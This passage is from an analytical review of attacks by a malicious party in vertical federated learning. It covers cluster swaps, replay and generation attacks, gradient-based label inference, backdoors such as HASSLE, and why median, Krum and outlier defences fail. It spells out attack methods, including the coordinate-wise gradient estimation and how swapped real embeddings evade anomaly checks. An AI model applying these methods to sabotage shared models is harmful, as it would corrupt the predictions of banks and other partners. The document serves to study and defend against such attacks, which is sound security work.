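Here θ_0 is the weights learned from correctly matched data, and θ_T is those learned after T swaps. The number of records is m, and ξ measures how different the exchanged rows can be. C depends on the loss, the size of the features and ξ. The term with ρ disappears if all the swaps are within classes. The limit applies only if training penalises large weights strongly enough.

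Suppose there are 60,000 records, ξ is 1 and all swaps are within classes. After 100 swaps, the weights have moved by at most 17% of their original length. After 245 swaps, roughly the square root of 60,000, this limit reaches 100%. The guarantee is useful only while T stays well below the square root of m.

The result covers every possible rearrangement of the rows, including a malicious one, so an attacker who could exchange only a few dozen of the 60,000 rows would have little influence on a linear model of this kind. A cluster swap is far larger, because exchanging all the rows of two equally large classes takes 30,000 swaps. For that many swaps, the formula's limit on how far the weights can move is at least 15,000 times their length, which is too loose to be useful.

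A weak guarantee doesn't prove that damage occurs, but for a complete swap the effect on the mean operator is easy to calculate. If every row from one class changes places with a row from the other, each of the second party's rows ends up with the opposite label, and that party's part of μ changes sign. Suppose also that every feature averages zero, that the two views are unrelated within each class, and that the penalty treats the two parties' weights separately. Then, apart from random variation, training gives the first party its usual weights θ_A and reverses the second party's weights θ_B. When the second party returns to its true rows, the classifier computes

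θ_A·x_A − θ_B·x_B

instead of the sum of the two terms. As in the four-class example, the damage depends on how much of the correct score comes from the malicious party.

Nock and colleagues also prove that, if there are few enough matching errors, records that a classifier trained without those errors would get right by a wide margin are still classified correctly. The 2018 version illustrates this with public datasets and simulated matching errors. On a white wine dataset, where margins ranged up to about 3, no record with a margin above about 0.5 changed class. On a credit card dataset, records were safe only above a margin of about 100, out of a maximum of 188, which left far fewer records protected.

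In the credit card data, the researchers matched records by sex, education, marital status and age, with some errors added, and on average about 15% of records were paired with one from the other class. Results improved by almost 20% when the matching algorithm used class labels to avoid such pairs. In *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, about 1% of the links in a loan-default dataset were wrong. The resulting model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that of a model trained on perfect links.

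When the second party had no labels, Nock and colleagues had it guess them. It kept the half of the matches that looked most reliable, copied the first party's labels to those records, and labelled its remaining records by their nearest neighbours. The first stage of Tasneem's attack is much the same, but the attacker infers classes from a few labels to cause the mismatches that a careful matching algorithm would avoid.

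*Causal Record Linkage* (2026) notes that when a study estimates a treatment's effect from linked databases, linkage errors that depend on people's characteristics can noticeably bias the estimate. A cluster swap is an extreme case of such an error, since a record's group determines which wrong data it receives.

The theory doesn't directly apply to Tasneem's attack, which targets neural networks, involves up to ten classes and may send the same row many times instead of rearranging the rows. Its conclusion that mismatches within a class do little harm is particularly uncertain for neural networks, but it holds in the fraud example. Reshuffling the telecoms company's data among the 11 victims, and separately among the 989 other customers, would lower the expected fraud rate among records with both signs only from 90% to about 85%.

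But suppose that there are two countries, equally common in both parties' data, and that a payment is suspicious exactly when it comes from a different country than the customer's phone. If the telecoms company reshuffled its data within each class, the countries would match for half of the normal payments and half of the suspicious ones. The model could then learn nothing, even though every payment would still be paired with data from its own class. A neural network could have learned this rule from the original data, but a linear classifier that received one number per party for the country couldn't.

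This case also weakens the assumption that a saboteur needs labels. The phone's country alone doesn't indicate whether a payment is suspicious, so labels wouldn't help the telecoms company sort its customers into groups. The company could just swap the two countries throughout training. The model would then learn that matching countries are suspicious, and it would get every payment wrong when given the true data.

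## How much damage has the swapping attack been shown to do?

Tasneem tested the cluster swap on three public datasets in a two-party system. With no defence, the attacked models classified between 42% and 66% of test records correctly. Those are poor scores for these datasets, but Tasneem doesn't report the same models' accuracy without an attack, so readers have to estimate the drop.

### The measured results

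MNIST has 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same size and format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Some of these, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, are hard to tell apart at 28 by 28 pixels. UCI-HAR, a human activity recognition dataset, comes from 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist while they walked, went up or down stairs, sat, stood or lay down. Each of its 10,299 records describes about two and a half seconds of activity with 561 numbers calculated from the phone's motion sensor readings.

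The table shows how well the malicious party sorted its records and how accurate the joint model was afterward. Clustering accuracy is presumably the share of records placed in the cluster that matches their true class.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | UCI-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Clustering accuracy | 86.55% | 72.22% | 87.12% |
| Model accuracy under attack, no defence | 42.3% | 45.7% | 65.6% |
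| The same, with gradient clipping | 42.3% | 45.7% | 65.6% |
| The same, with anomaly detection | 41.8% | 45.6% | 64.7% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on the image datasets and 17% on UCI-HAR. Neither defence helped. All three accuracies were unchanged to the last digit with gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradients, and slightly lower with a detector that looks for unusual embeddings.

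Better clustering was not associated with lower model accuracy across the datasets. The malicious party clustered the UCI-HAR samples best, yet the model's accuracy under attack was highest on that dataset. But the datasets differ in other ways, and the top model may have relied less on the malicious party's features in UCI-HAR.

On MNIST alone, the attack did far more harm when the malicious party had more labels, and so cleaner clusters. Accuracy under attack was 78.2% when the party had correct labels for 0.5% of the records, and 31.1% when it had them for 10%. Tasneem writes that accuracy declines steadily between these two points, but gives no figures for the points in between. Ten percent of MNIST's training images would be 6,000 labelled examples, which is a lot for an attacker to obtain.

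Tasneem also compared four ways of choosing the false embeddings on MNIST.

| Swap strategy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most distant cluster | 46.04% |
| Random cluster | 71.69% |
| Round-robin | 75.99% |
| Random records | 88.71% |

This comparison supports the idea that a false link does more damage than a missing one. The model stayed fairly accurate when the party sent embeddings of randomly chosen records, but was 13 to 43 percentage points less accurate when the party swapped whole clusters. The effect of labels also fits this idea. Swapping clusters unrelated to the classes would amount to sending random records, so poor clusters should leave accuracy closer to 88.71%.

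### How far did accuracy fall?

*VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a software library and benchmark for VFL, reports 97.3% accuracy on MNIST without an attack, using a top model with one trainable layer. Compared with this rough baseline, accuracy under Tasneem's attack was 51 to 55 points lower in the main tests and 19 to 66 points lower across the range of labels. Tasneem's system may have used different networks or a different training length, so its normal accuracy could be several points away from 97.3%. The benchmark's 13 datasets do not include Fashion-MNIST or UCI-HAR.

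Tasneem's own figures also suggest that the attack did serious damage on MNIST, even if the outside baseline is wrong. Sending random records is unlikely to improve a model, so the normal accuracy was probably at least 88.71%. If all four strategies were tried on the same system, the most-distant swap therefore lowered accuracy by at least 42 points.

A bank would also want to know whether the attacked model was worse than one it could have trained alone. Tasneem doesn't report how accurate the honest party's model would be without a partner, but the random-record test may be a substitute. If the malicious party replaced every embedding at random, its contribution carried no information, so the test's 88.71% accuracy is roughly what the honest party could achieve alone, and the bank would have been much better off without a partner. If the malicious party replaced only some embeddings, the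 model could still have learned from the rest, and 88.71% would overstate what the honest party could achieve alone.

Another missing figure is the model's accuracy while the swaps continued. If the damage came from switching from swapped to correct embeddings, the model should have been accurate on the swapped ones and inaccurate on the correct ones. If it scored 46% on both, the problem would be poor training, perhaps because several clusters received the same embeddings. The loss of accuracy would be the same, but the bank could notice it before the model went into use.

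### Two figures for the same attack

For the most-distant swap with no defence, Tasneem reports an MNIST accuracy of 42.3% in the tests of defences and 46.04% in the comparison of strategies. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The malicious party may have had more labels in one test than in the other, since both figures lie between those for 0.5% and 10% of the labels. The two runs may also have differed by chance.

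Repeated runs would help settle this, but Tasneem reports none and gives no error bars. By contrast, *VFLIP* (2024), which proposes a defence against backdoors in VFL, averages its main results over five runs with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training.

Accuracy varies very little in honest training on MNIST, where Zou and colleagues report 97.3% plus or minus 0.1 points. Training under attack can be much less stable. Zhao and colleagues tested one backdoor attack on a dataset of vehicle signals and saw its success rate fall from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the data, then return to 100% two passes later. That attack works differently from a cluster swap, but its results show how much a single measurement can depend on when training stops.

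The cluster swap adds its own randomness because a Gaussian mixture model usually starts from random values, so two runs can produce different clusters and different pairs. The gap between 42.3% and 46.04% is about 370 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Each digit accounts for about 1,000 images, so a change in one digit's partner could be enough to explain the gap.

An uncertainty of this size wouldn't change the finding that the most-distant swap does the most harm, because the next strategy is more than 25 points behind. But random-cluster and round-robin swaps are only 4.3 points apart, so their order could be due to chance.

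### Why would round-robin swapping do less harm?

A round-robin swap also gives whole groups of records the wrong embeddings, but the model was 30 points more accurate under it than under the most-distant swap. In the previous section's four-class example, any fixed one-to-one exchange that moved every group did equal damage. Several differences could explain the gap, and Tasneem's description doesn't rule out any of them.

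In the round-robin swap, each cluster's partner may have changed during training. "Round-robin" could mean a fixed cycle, but it could also mean that cluster 1 receives cluster 2's embeddings in one pass through the data and cluster 3's in the next. The server would then have no stable link to learn and would come to rely on the honest party. If so, the most-distant swap was so harmful because its partners were consistent, rather than because they were far apart. The random-cluster swap could also have lacked a stable link if the party drew new partners during training.

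Sorting errors are another possibility. About 13% of the MNIST images were in the wrong cluster, usually because two digits look alike, as 4 and 9 do. If a 9 is sorted among the 4s and the party exchanges the 4s with the 9s, that image receives the embedding of a 9, which is correct. If the party exchanges the 4s with the 0s instead, the image still receives a wrong embedding. Errors therefore weaken exchanges between similar digits more than exchanges between dissimilar ones. Even a small weakening can matter. In the four-class example, accuracy with true embeddings was 3% when the party swapped every record, but 66% when it swapped 87% of them. However, a round-robin order based on arbitrary cluster numbers would pair similar digits only occasionally.

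Harmless exchanges between clusters of the same digit probably aren't the reason, although Tasneem doesn't give the number of clusters. Even with 20 clusters, two per digit, the next cluster in an arbitrary numbering would contain the same digit only about one time in 19.

The strategies may also have affected different numbers of records. Tasneem doesn't say whether every cluster was a "target" cluster or what share of records the party swapped. Accuracy would be close to 50% if the party targeted five of the ten digits and the model misclassified nearly all of their records, or if the party targeted all ten and the model misclassified half the records of each.

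A breakdown of which digits the model mistook for which would have narrowed the possibilities. If each digit was always swapped with the same other digit, most of the errors on a digit should be predictions of its swap partner. Errors spread evenly over the other digits would suggest that the partners changed, and errors on only a few digits would suggest that the party swapped only those.

### Would the damage be similar with real partners?

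MNIST images don't come divided between parties, so a researcher who uses them for VFL has to split the pixels, for example by giving each party half of every image. Tasneem doesn't describe the split for any of the three datasets. The split affects how much damage a party can do, because a party can do little harm if the top model barely uses its features. A party with the middle of each image would have far more influence than one with the mostly blank edges.

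Artificial splits are common in this field. According to *MARS-VFL*, a 2025 benchmark, few real VFL datasets are public, due to privacy concerns. *VertiBench* (Wu et al., 2024) provides methods for splitting datasets, as well as a real dataset for cases where the parties hold images.

Zhao and colleagues found that results from artificial splits can be misleading. They tested nine backdoor attacks, which are meant to leave general accuracy intact. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers split artificially, eight of the nine changed accuracy by less than one point. On KUHAR, a human activity dataset that divides naturally between two parties, five lowered it by more than 20 points, including one that cut it from 62.93% to 12.43%. On the vehicle data, which also has a natural division, all nine changed it by less than one point. A cluster swap could likewise do much more or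 much less harm on real data than on MNIST. Tasneem lists tests on noisier, real-world datasets as future work.

Accuracy can also hide the damage when one class is rare. In the invented fraud example, the attacked model catches 1 victim instead of 9, but its accuracy falls only from 99.7% to 95.1%. MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size, so a large drop in accuracy there doesn't indicate how large the drop would be in fraud detection, or how much a small drop would matter.

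### An experiment that would settle the size of the effect

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a follow-up or code for the attack. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues appeared five months after Tasneem's paper but covers only backdoors. A replication would need fairly modest hardware. Tasneem ran every test on one desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4080, and the library by Zou and colleagues is public and can run on a single graphics card or an ordinary processor.

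The experiment would need to train the same system under each of the following conditions.

| Training condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Both parties honest | What is the normal accuracy? |
| Honest party alone | Is the attacked model worse than having no partner? |
| Random records sent throughout | What does erasing the link cost? |
| Fixed one-to-one swap, arbitrary pairs | What does a false link cost? |
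| Fixed one-to-one swap, distant pairs | Does distance matter? |
| Every cluster replaced by its most distant one | Does it matter if several clusters receive the same embeddings? |
| Swap partners that change during training | Does consistency matter? |

Researchers should run each swap first with groups based on the true labels, then with clusters that the attacker built from 1% of the labels. If distant pairs did more harm than arbitrary ones only with the attacker's clusters, sorting errors would probably be the reason. Researchers should also vary the share of swapped records and measure overall and per-class accuracy with both swapped and true embeddings.

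Testing on MNIST, with each image cut in half, would allow a comparison with Tasneem's figures. Testing on KUHAR (18 classes, 20,750 records) and the vehicle data (3 classes, 78,823 records) would show whether the result holds for natural splits, since both have exactly two parties.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the average and variation over several seeds and successive passes through the data, instead of one final figure. If accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs, five runs per condition would give a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between two conditions. That would be precise enough to confirm a 30-point gap between swap strategies, but not a 4-point gap.

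## How does it differ from other attacks by a single party?

The cluster swap lowers overall accuracy, and the malicious party sends false embeddings only during training. Most other published attacks by a VFL participant are targeted. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer for certain records, such as "approve" for a client's loan application, without noticeably changing its other answers.

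Some targeted attacks start only once the model is in use. Qiu and colleagues describe two, the replay attack and the generation attack. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and PGAC, the method in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu and Jiang, 2025), aim for the same result with less knowledge. Backdoor attacks also interfere with training. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) describes one by a single party, and *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one by several parties working together.

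In the table, the success rate of a targeted attack is the share of test records that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The datasets and the attackers' shares of the features differ, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Aim | When the party cheats | What it needs to know | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster swap | lower accuracy overall | training | labels of 0.5% to 10% of records | 42.3% accuracy on MNIST |
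| Replay and generation | chosen answer | inference, optionally training too | predicted probabilities, or about 1% of the labels | nearly 90% success with 10% of the features and two classes |
| VTarbel | chosen answer | inference | predicted classes | 38% to 96% success |
| PGAC | chosen answer | inference | labelled images from another source | 89% to 96% average success |
| HASSLE | chosen answer | training and inference | one record of the chosen class | over 99% success on four datasets, 85% on a fifth |
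| Cooperative backdoor | chosen answer | training and inference | some labelled records | 30% higher success than earlier backdoors |

### Replay and generation attacks

Qiu and colleagues describe their work as the first study of the Byzantine Generals Problem in VFL with a single malicious party. The analogy is loose, because the generals have to agree on a plan, whereas in VFL the top model alone determines the output. The researchers acknowledge that VFL has no clear definition of consensus. Their practical concern is that partners usually judge each other's honesty by how well the model performs in training, which gives no protection against a party that starts cheating afterwards.

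In the replay attack, a financial company that supplies features for a bank's loan model follows the protocol throughout training. It then looks for records that the model confidently assigns to the company's target class, "approve", and stores their embeddings. When a paying client applies for a loan, the company sends the bank a stored embedding of a real, creditworthy customer instead of the client's own.

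In the generation attack, the company constructs an embedding that need not belong to anyone. It starts from a vector of zeros, v, and tries to reduce

ℓ(v) = max_{i≠t} p_i(v) − p_t(v)

where t is the class it wants and p_i(v) is the probability the model gives to class i. The value turns negative once t is the model's first choice. The company can't calculate the gradient, because it has neither the top model nor the bank's embedding, so it estimates the slope one coordinate at a time:

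g_i ≈ [ℓ(v + h·e_i) − ℓ(v − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step. If h is 0.01 and the two values of ℓ are 0.302 and 0.298, the slope is 0.2, so lowering that coordinate should help. Each estimate takes two predictions, and Qiu and colleagues allowed 300 estimates by default. A client may be able to apply for a loan only once, so the company uses other customers whom the model confidently rejects to prepare the vector in advance.

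Both attacks use the model's predicted probabilities. A party that can't see those probabilities can train a stand-in for the top model on its own features and a few labelled records, but the attacks then succeed less often.

Qiu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight public datasets, mostly with two parties, and varied the attacker's share of the features from 10% to 90%. After honest training, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on three two-class datasets (company bankruptcies, ad clicks and film reviews) once the attacker had more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than half. On a facial-expression dataset, the attack reached 99% only when the attacker had 90% of the features.

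The paper suggests two reasons for these differences. Dividing a table keeps each attribute whole, but dividing an image can cut the object in half. The facial expression model was also only about 60% accurate, so even genuine features of the chosen class often failed to make it predict that class.

### Gaining influence during training

An attacker with few features may be unable to change a prediction because the top model gives its embedding too little weight. For this case, Qiu and colleagues add a poisoning phase. Halfway through training, the attacker starts adding the same random vector to its embeddings of a few records from the class it wants predicted. In the main tests, it altered 1% of that class, or 50 images in CIFAR-10. The top model learns to associate the vector with the class and becomes more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings.

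The added vector rarely changed a prediction by itself, but it made the other attacks stronger. With half of CIFAR-10's features, the generation attack's success rate rose from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's rose from 30% to 47%.

The main result, success with only 10% of the features, also depends on the poisoning phase. The abstract reports a success rate of nearly 90% on a two-class task, but the paper later reports over 99% for the bankruptcy data under the same conditions and doesn't explain the difference.

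Both figures are high, but similar results shouldn't be expected on other data. The bankruptcy dataset has 95 attributes, so the attacker had nine or ten of them, and a single attribute such as a company's debt could be enough to decide the class. On CIFAR-10, the attacks did not perform well with 10% of the features. Even with 30%, the generation attack's success rate ranged from 0.01% to 87%, depending on the original class and the attacker's target class.

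### The same false message at another time

In both the replay attack and the cluster swap, the attacking party sends real embeddings that belong to other records. It does this only at inference in the replay attack and only during training in the cluster swap.

For general damage, it may not matter whether the attack happens during training or after it. In the four-class example, accuracy falls from 90% to about 3% if the telecoms company exchanges the groups' embeddings only once the model is in use. It falls by the same amount if the company makes the exchange throughout training and then stops.

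Waiting is also simpler because the company behaves honestly until the bank has tested the model, so it doesn't have to guess when the test will happen. It can also use the finished bottom model's embeddings to sort its records. It's then unclear why an attacker would choose the harder option of swapping during training.

One difference is that the damage from a training-time swap stays in the top model. If an intruder in the telecoms company's systems makes the swap after training, the bank's model recovers as soon as the company removes the intruder. If the intruder makes it during training, the model remains broken until the bank retrains it. Once the intruder is gone, the company's embeddings would be correct, so checking them against its records would reveal nothing wrong. The training-time swap therefore suits an attacker that expects to lose access or face an inspection later, while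 one with lasting access would have less reason to choose it.

Tasneem doesn't compare the two timings. Qiu and colleagues write that an untargeted attack at inference should be easier than a targeted one, because failed targeted attempts often produced a different wrong answer. For example, embeddings meant to get dogs classified as cats got some of them classified as deer. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure the loss of accuracy from an untargeted attack.

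That observation may also explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. In Tasneem's tests, exchanging the most distant clusters did the most harm. Qiu and colleagues generally found it easier to change a prediction to a similar class. Their generation attack made the model classify 87% of horses as deer but only 0.01% as cars. But they counted only changes to the chosen class, whereas Tasneem counted every wrong answer. If the chosen class was deer, a horse classified as a dog would count as a success only by Tasneem's measure.

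### What determines a party's influence?

A party's share of the features only roughly indicates its influence. Qiu and colleagues show this with a dataset of 20,000 Android apps. One party holds a table of each app's permissions and other characteristics, and the other holds its written description. An attacker with the table succeeded 100% of the time with either the replay or the generation attack. An attacker with the description also always succeeded with the generation attack, but only 22% of the time with the replay attack. The table is much more useful for classifying the apps, so replacing it with another app's table changes far more predictions.

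The position of the features can also matter. On handwritten digits, the attack by Tan and colleagues succeeded 39% of the time when each party had half of every image, and 92% of the time in another test where the attacker had 60% of the pixels, chosen at random. The extra ten percentage points of the image would hardly account for such a large increase. The position of the pixels may explain it if the equal split cut each image into two contiguous halves, because pixels scattered over the whole image show the shape of a digit much better than one half does.

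Adding parties can help or hinder the attacker. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and divided the rest among up to nine other parties, and the attacks became more successful as parties were added. When Tan and colleagues divided the features equally among two to ten parties, their attack became less successful as the number grew. The results are compatible because new parties took features from the attacker's strongest opponent in the first study, whereas the attacker also lost features in the second.

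Liu and Jiang's result is harder to reconcile with the others. They gave the active party half of each image and divided the other half among the attacker and the remaining parties. With 32 parties, the attacker had less than 2% of the features, yet its success rate was still 85%. Qiu and colleagues' attacker often failed on images even with 30% of the features. PGAC might do better because it alters the attacker's input so that the prediction depends as little as possible on what the other parties send, but Liu and Jiang don't explain how so few pixels could outweigh half an image.

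The same applies to the cluster swap, which did no harm in the four-class example when the top model relied on the other party. A bank should therefore gauge its exposure by measuring how much accuracy it would lose without a partner, since counting the partner's features could be misleading.

An attacker able to break into several parties would also have to find out which ones the model relies on. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, treat the choice of which parties to corrupt as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far. Here each machine is a set of parties to corrupt, and the payout is the success of the attack. There are 560 ways to choose three parties out of 16, so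 trying every set quickly becomes impractical, and their method concentrates on the sets that look most promising. In the usual two-party project, the problem doesn't arise because an outside attacker has only one passive party to corrupt.

### Attacking with less knowledge

Tan and colleagues object that earlier attackers needed information a passive party wouldn't have, such as labelled records or the model's predicted probabilities. Their attacker needs only the predicted class of each record, which they assume the active party returns to everyone. It participates honestly in the first predictions, which cover roughly 10% of the test records in most of their experiments, and uses the predicted classes as labels to train a model that imitates the joint one. It then uses this model to alter its features for the remaining records.

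The active party in these tests also checked for unusual embeddings and refused to give a prediction when it found one. VTarbel succeeded between 38% and 96% of the time across eight combinations of model and dataset. These figures include records that the model would have assigned to the chosen class anyway. For film reviews, where half the records belong to that class, the rate was already 45% without an attack, so the attack accounts for only part of the 96%. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the rate from 9% to about 90%.

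Tan and colleagues ran the method of Qiu and colleagues under the same conditions. It never succeeded against one type of check, and its success rate against another ranged from 0% to 69%. The comparison puts that method at a disadvantage, because the attacker had only four labelled records per class, compared with 50 in the original CIFAR-10 tests. Still, the results suggest that embeddings designed to sway the model as much as possible tend to look different from honest parties' embeddings.

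In a simpler variant, which resembles the replay attack, the attacker sent its genuine features from records that the model had already assigned to the chosen class. This succeeded between 36% and 73% of the time. In every case it did much better than chance but worse than the full method, which reached about 90%. Real data from the wrong record can therefore change many predictions even when the server checks for unusual embeddings. The cluster swap relies on the same kind of data.

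Liu and Jiang's attack, PGAC, needs no predictions from the server and no labels for the training records, only labelled images from another source. In one of their datasets, the joint model might classify webcam pictures of office objects while the attacker has labelled product photographs from Amazon. The attacker adapts what it learns from the photographs to its own half of the webcam pictures and trains a stand-in for the top model. With 100 labelled images per class, the attack had average success rates of 96%, 94% and 89% on three collections of images. Labelled images from the real training data would have added only about four percentage points.

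The cluster swap also depends on labelled records. If images from elsewhere are good enough to imitate the top model, they may also be good enough to help sort records into classes. But the result may not carry over to the kind of data that most VFL projects use. Pictures of office objects are easy to find, while a telecoms company would have trouble finding another company's customer records with the fraud cases marked.

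### Backdoors planted during training

The attacker in HASSLE starts with a single record that it knows belongs to the chosen class. He and Chang suggest it could get this by bribing a customer of both companies or stealing a password. The attacker then identifies other records of that class from the gradients the server returns.

For a top model with one layer, the gradient for a record's embedding is

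∂L/∂h = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) · w_c

where w_c contains the weights that lead from the embedding to the score for class c, and p_c − y_c is the gradient for that score, which is negative only for the correct class. An untrained model gives all classes roughly the same probability. With ten classes, the correct one therefore has a coefficient of about −0.9, and each of the others has one of about 0.1, so the weights for the correct class largely determine the gradient's direction. If the ten weight vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, gradients for two records of the same class point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1. For records of different classes, the similarity is about −0.11. He and Chang extend the idea to top models with several layers. In their two-party tests, every record that the method assigned to the chosen class did belong to it.

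With a method this precise, the cluster swap would depend less on known labels, since the saboteur only needs to know which records belong together. However, Zhao and colleagues found another form of label inference unreliable on some data, so the result would need to be confirmed outside He and Chang's tests.

During training, the HASSLE attacker replaces its embeddings for the identified records with one artificial embedding, which it keeps improving using the returned gradients. The top model learns to associate that embedding with the chosen class. At inference, the attacker sends the same embedding for any record it wants the model to misclassify.

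He and Chang also try to make the top model rely more on the attacker. Before joint training begins, the attacker trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data, so that its embeddings are useful from the first round. Tasneem's saboteur also trains an encoder without labels, but uses it to sort records. He and Chang's pretraining might increase the damage from a cluster swap by making the top model rely more on the malicious party. No published test has combined this pretraining with a cluster swap.

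Lee and colleagues describe attackers who control several parties, such as captured drones that feed video to a military command centre. The attackers share their features with each other to get a more complete view of each record. Each then guesses which records belong to the chosen class, and they settle disagreements by majority vote. Each attacker adds its part of a trigger to the selected records. Unlike the HASSLE attacker, they don't use the server's gradients to infer labels, so hiding the gradients wouldn't prevent the inference.

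In tests on five image datasets, Lee and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate for their attack than for two earlier backdoors, with similar accuracy on ordinary records. The attack also worked better when more of the attackers could communicate. The single attacker in Tasneem's two-party system has no one to pool information with and has to sort records from one partial view.

### Success rates and lost accuracy

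A backdoor's success rate doesn't measure how much damage a party could do to the model in general. If a financial company used a backdoor with a 100% success rate to get 10 of 100,000 loan applications approved, the model's overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

A cluster swap would work poorly as a targeted attack. Under the swap, the model classifies 42.3% of MNIST images correctly. If the other 57.7% were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong digit would get it only about 6% of the time.

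Backdoor attackers try to keep accuracy on ordinary records high, and papers on backdoors usually report it. The analysis by Lee and colleagues predicts some loss, because the attackers' changes can keep training from settling where it otherwise would, and the gap grows with the size of the changes. Some backdoors in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues lowered accuracy considerably, but this was an unwanted side effect. A party that set out to lower accuracy might do far more harm.

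Targeted attacks at inference can be more informative about general damage when the attacker uses them on nearly every record, as Tan and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, at least 88% of all test records ended up in the chosen class, although only 10% belonged there. The model's accuracy was therefore at most 22%, well below the 42.3% that Tasneem measured on MNIST, an easier dataset. Such an attack would be hard to overlook because almost every prediction would be the same. A cluster swap can spread the wrong answers over many classes, so the bank might not notice the attack until it compared the predictions with the true outcomes. In fraud detection, those outcomes may not be known until customers complain.

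## Why do robust averaging and outlier checks miss it?

Most Byzantine defences from HFL compare the parties' updates, but in VFL the parties send embeddings, which aren't comparable across parties. A VFL server can still check one party's messages for unusual values, but this misses a cluster swap because its values are ordinary.

### How a median removes a bad update

Suppose three branches of one bank train a small model with two parameters. In one round, the honest branches propose changing the parameters by (0.9, −0.5) and (1.1, −0.4), and a malicious third branch proposes (−8, 6). The average is (−2.0, 1.7), so the malicious branch has reversed the direction of both changes. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter instead, which gives (0.9, −0.4). The malicious branch couldn't change this result by making its proposal more extreme.

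The trimmed mean is similar. It discards the q highest and q lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With three branches and q = 1, this leaves only the median.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, distinguish rules like these, which filter each parameter separately, from rules that filter whole updates by the distances between them. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a rule of the second kind. It gives each update g_k the score

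score(k) = Σ_{j∈N(k)} ‖g_k − g_j‖²

and uses only the update with the lowest score. N(k) contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_k, where n is the number of parties and f the number of malicious ones. With five branches and one attacker, each update has two neighbours. With three branches it would have none, so Krum needs a larger group.

FLTrust compares updates with a trusted reference instead of with each other. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server calculates its own update from a small, clean dataset and trusts each party according to how closely the direction of its update matches. If the bank's head office calculated (1.0, −0.5), the cosine similarity would be above 0.99 for both honest branches and −0.98 for the malicious one. This can work with up to about 60% of the parties malicious.

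### Why embeddings have no useful median

Suppose the bank, the telecoms company and an online retailer train a VFL model, and each sends a two-number embedding for the same customer. The bank sends (2.1, −0.3), the telecoms company (−0.8, 1.7) and the retailer (0.4, 0.6). The coordinate-wise median is (0.4, 0.6), which is the retailer's embedding. The server would discard the other two parties' information about the customer, although all three parties are honest.

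If the telecoms company sends another customer's embedding, (0.9, 0.2), the median becomes (0.9, 0.2), so the server keeps the false embedding and discards the two correct ones. With other numbers it might do the opposite, because a vector's position between the others has nothing to do with whether it belongs to the right customer.

The distances between parties' embeddings are just as arbitrary. If the first layer of the top model computes z = Σ_k W_k h_k + b, where W_k contains the weights for party k's embedding, then for any invertible matrix A

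W_k h_k = (W_k A⁻¹)(A h_k)

The retailer could reverse the sign of every number in its embedding, and the top model would make the same predictions if the signs of the matching weights were also reversed. But the retailer's embedding would now be (−0.4, −0.6), at a different distance from the other parties' embeddings.

To build a trusted reference for the telecoms company's embeddings, the bank would need that company's data on some of the customers, which it doesn't have. A two-party project also has no majority to rely on. Even if the two vectors were comparable, the median of two numbers is their average.

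The bank could look for a majority among records instead of parties. Each record in a batch produces a gradient for the same top-model weights, so the server could compare these gradients and use their median instead of their average. This might limit the damage if the telecoms company swapped a few records, but if it swapped all of them, nearly every gradient would reinforce the false link.

### Recent horizontal defences

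Newer methods are better at catching subtle attacks, but they still rely on updates being comparable across parties. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) combines two scores for each party. One rises as the party's update gets closer to others, leaving out its nearest and farthest neighbours. The other falls if the update belongs to a suspiciously uniform group, since attackers who work together may send nearly identical updates.

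Tests of PRODIGY on CIFAR-10 used ten parties, three of them malicious, and gave the parties very different mixtures of image classes. In one set-up, the attackers sent updates that differed only slightly from the honest average. Versions of the median, trimmed mean and Krum all fell to 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, while PRODIGY reached 56%, compared with 58% without an attack.

The older rules failed partly because the honest parties' data differed so much that their updates differed too. Ergisi and colleagues found that a malicious update could be closer to an honest update than another honest update was. Unlike VFL parties, these parties at least had the same kind of features and trained the same model.

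*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares updates less directly. The server compresses and decompresses each update, then records five statistics, including how much the update changed and how much smaller it became. Parties whose statistics differ greatly from the majority's get less weight in a coordinate-wise median. With 9 malicious parties out of 25, the method had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others.

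A VFL server could calculate those five statistics for embeddings, even ones of different lengths. But honest parties' embeddings might compress differently because their features differ, and a real customer's embedding would compress normally even if a party sent it for the wrong customer. The final median would still need comparable coordinates.

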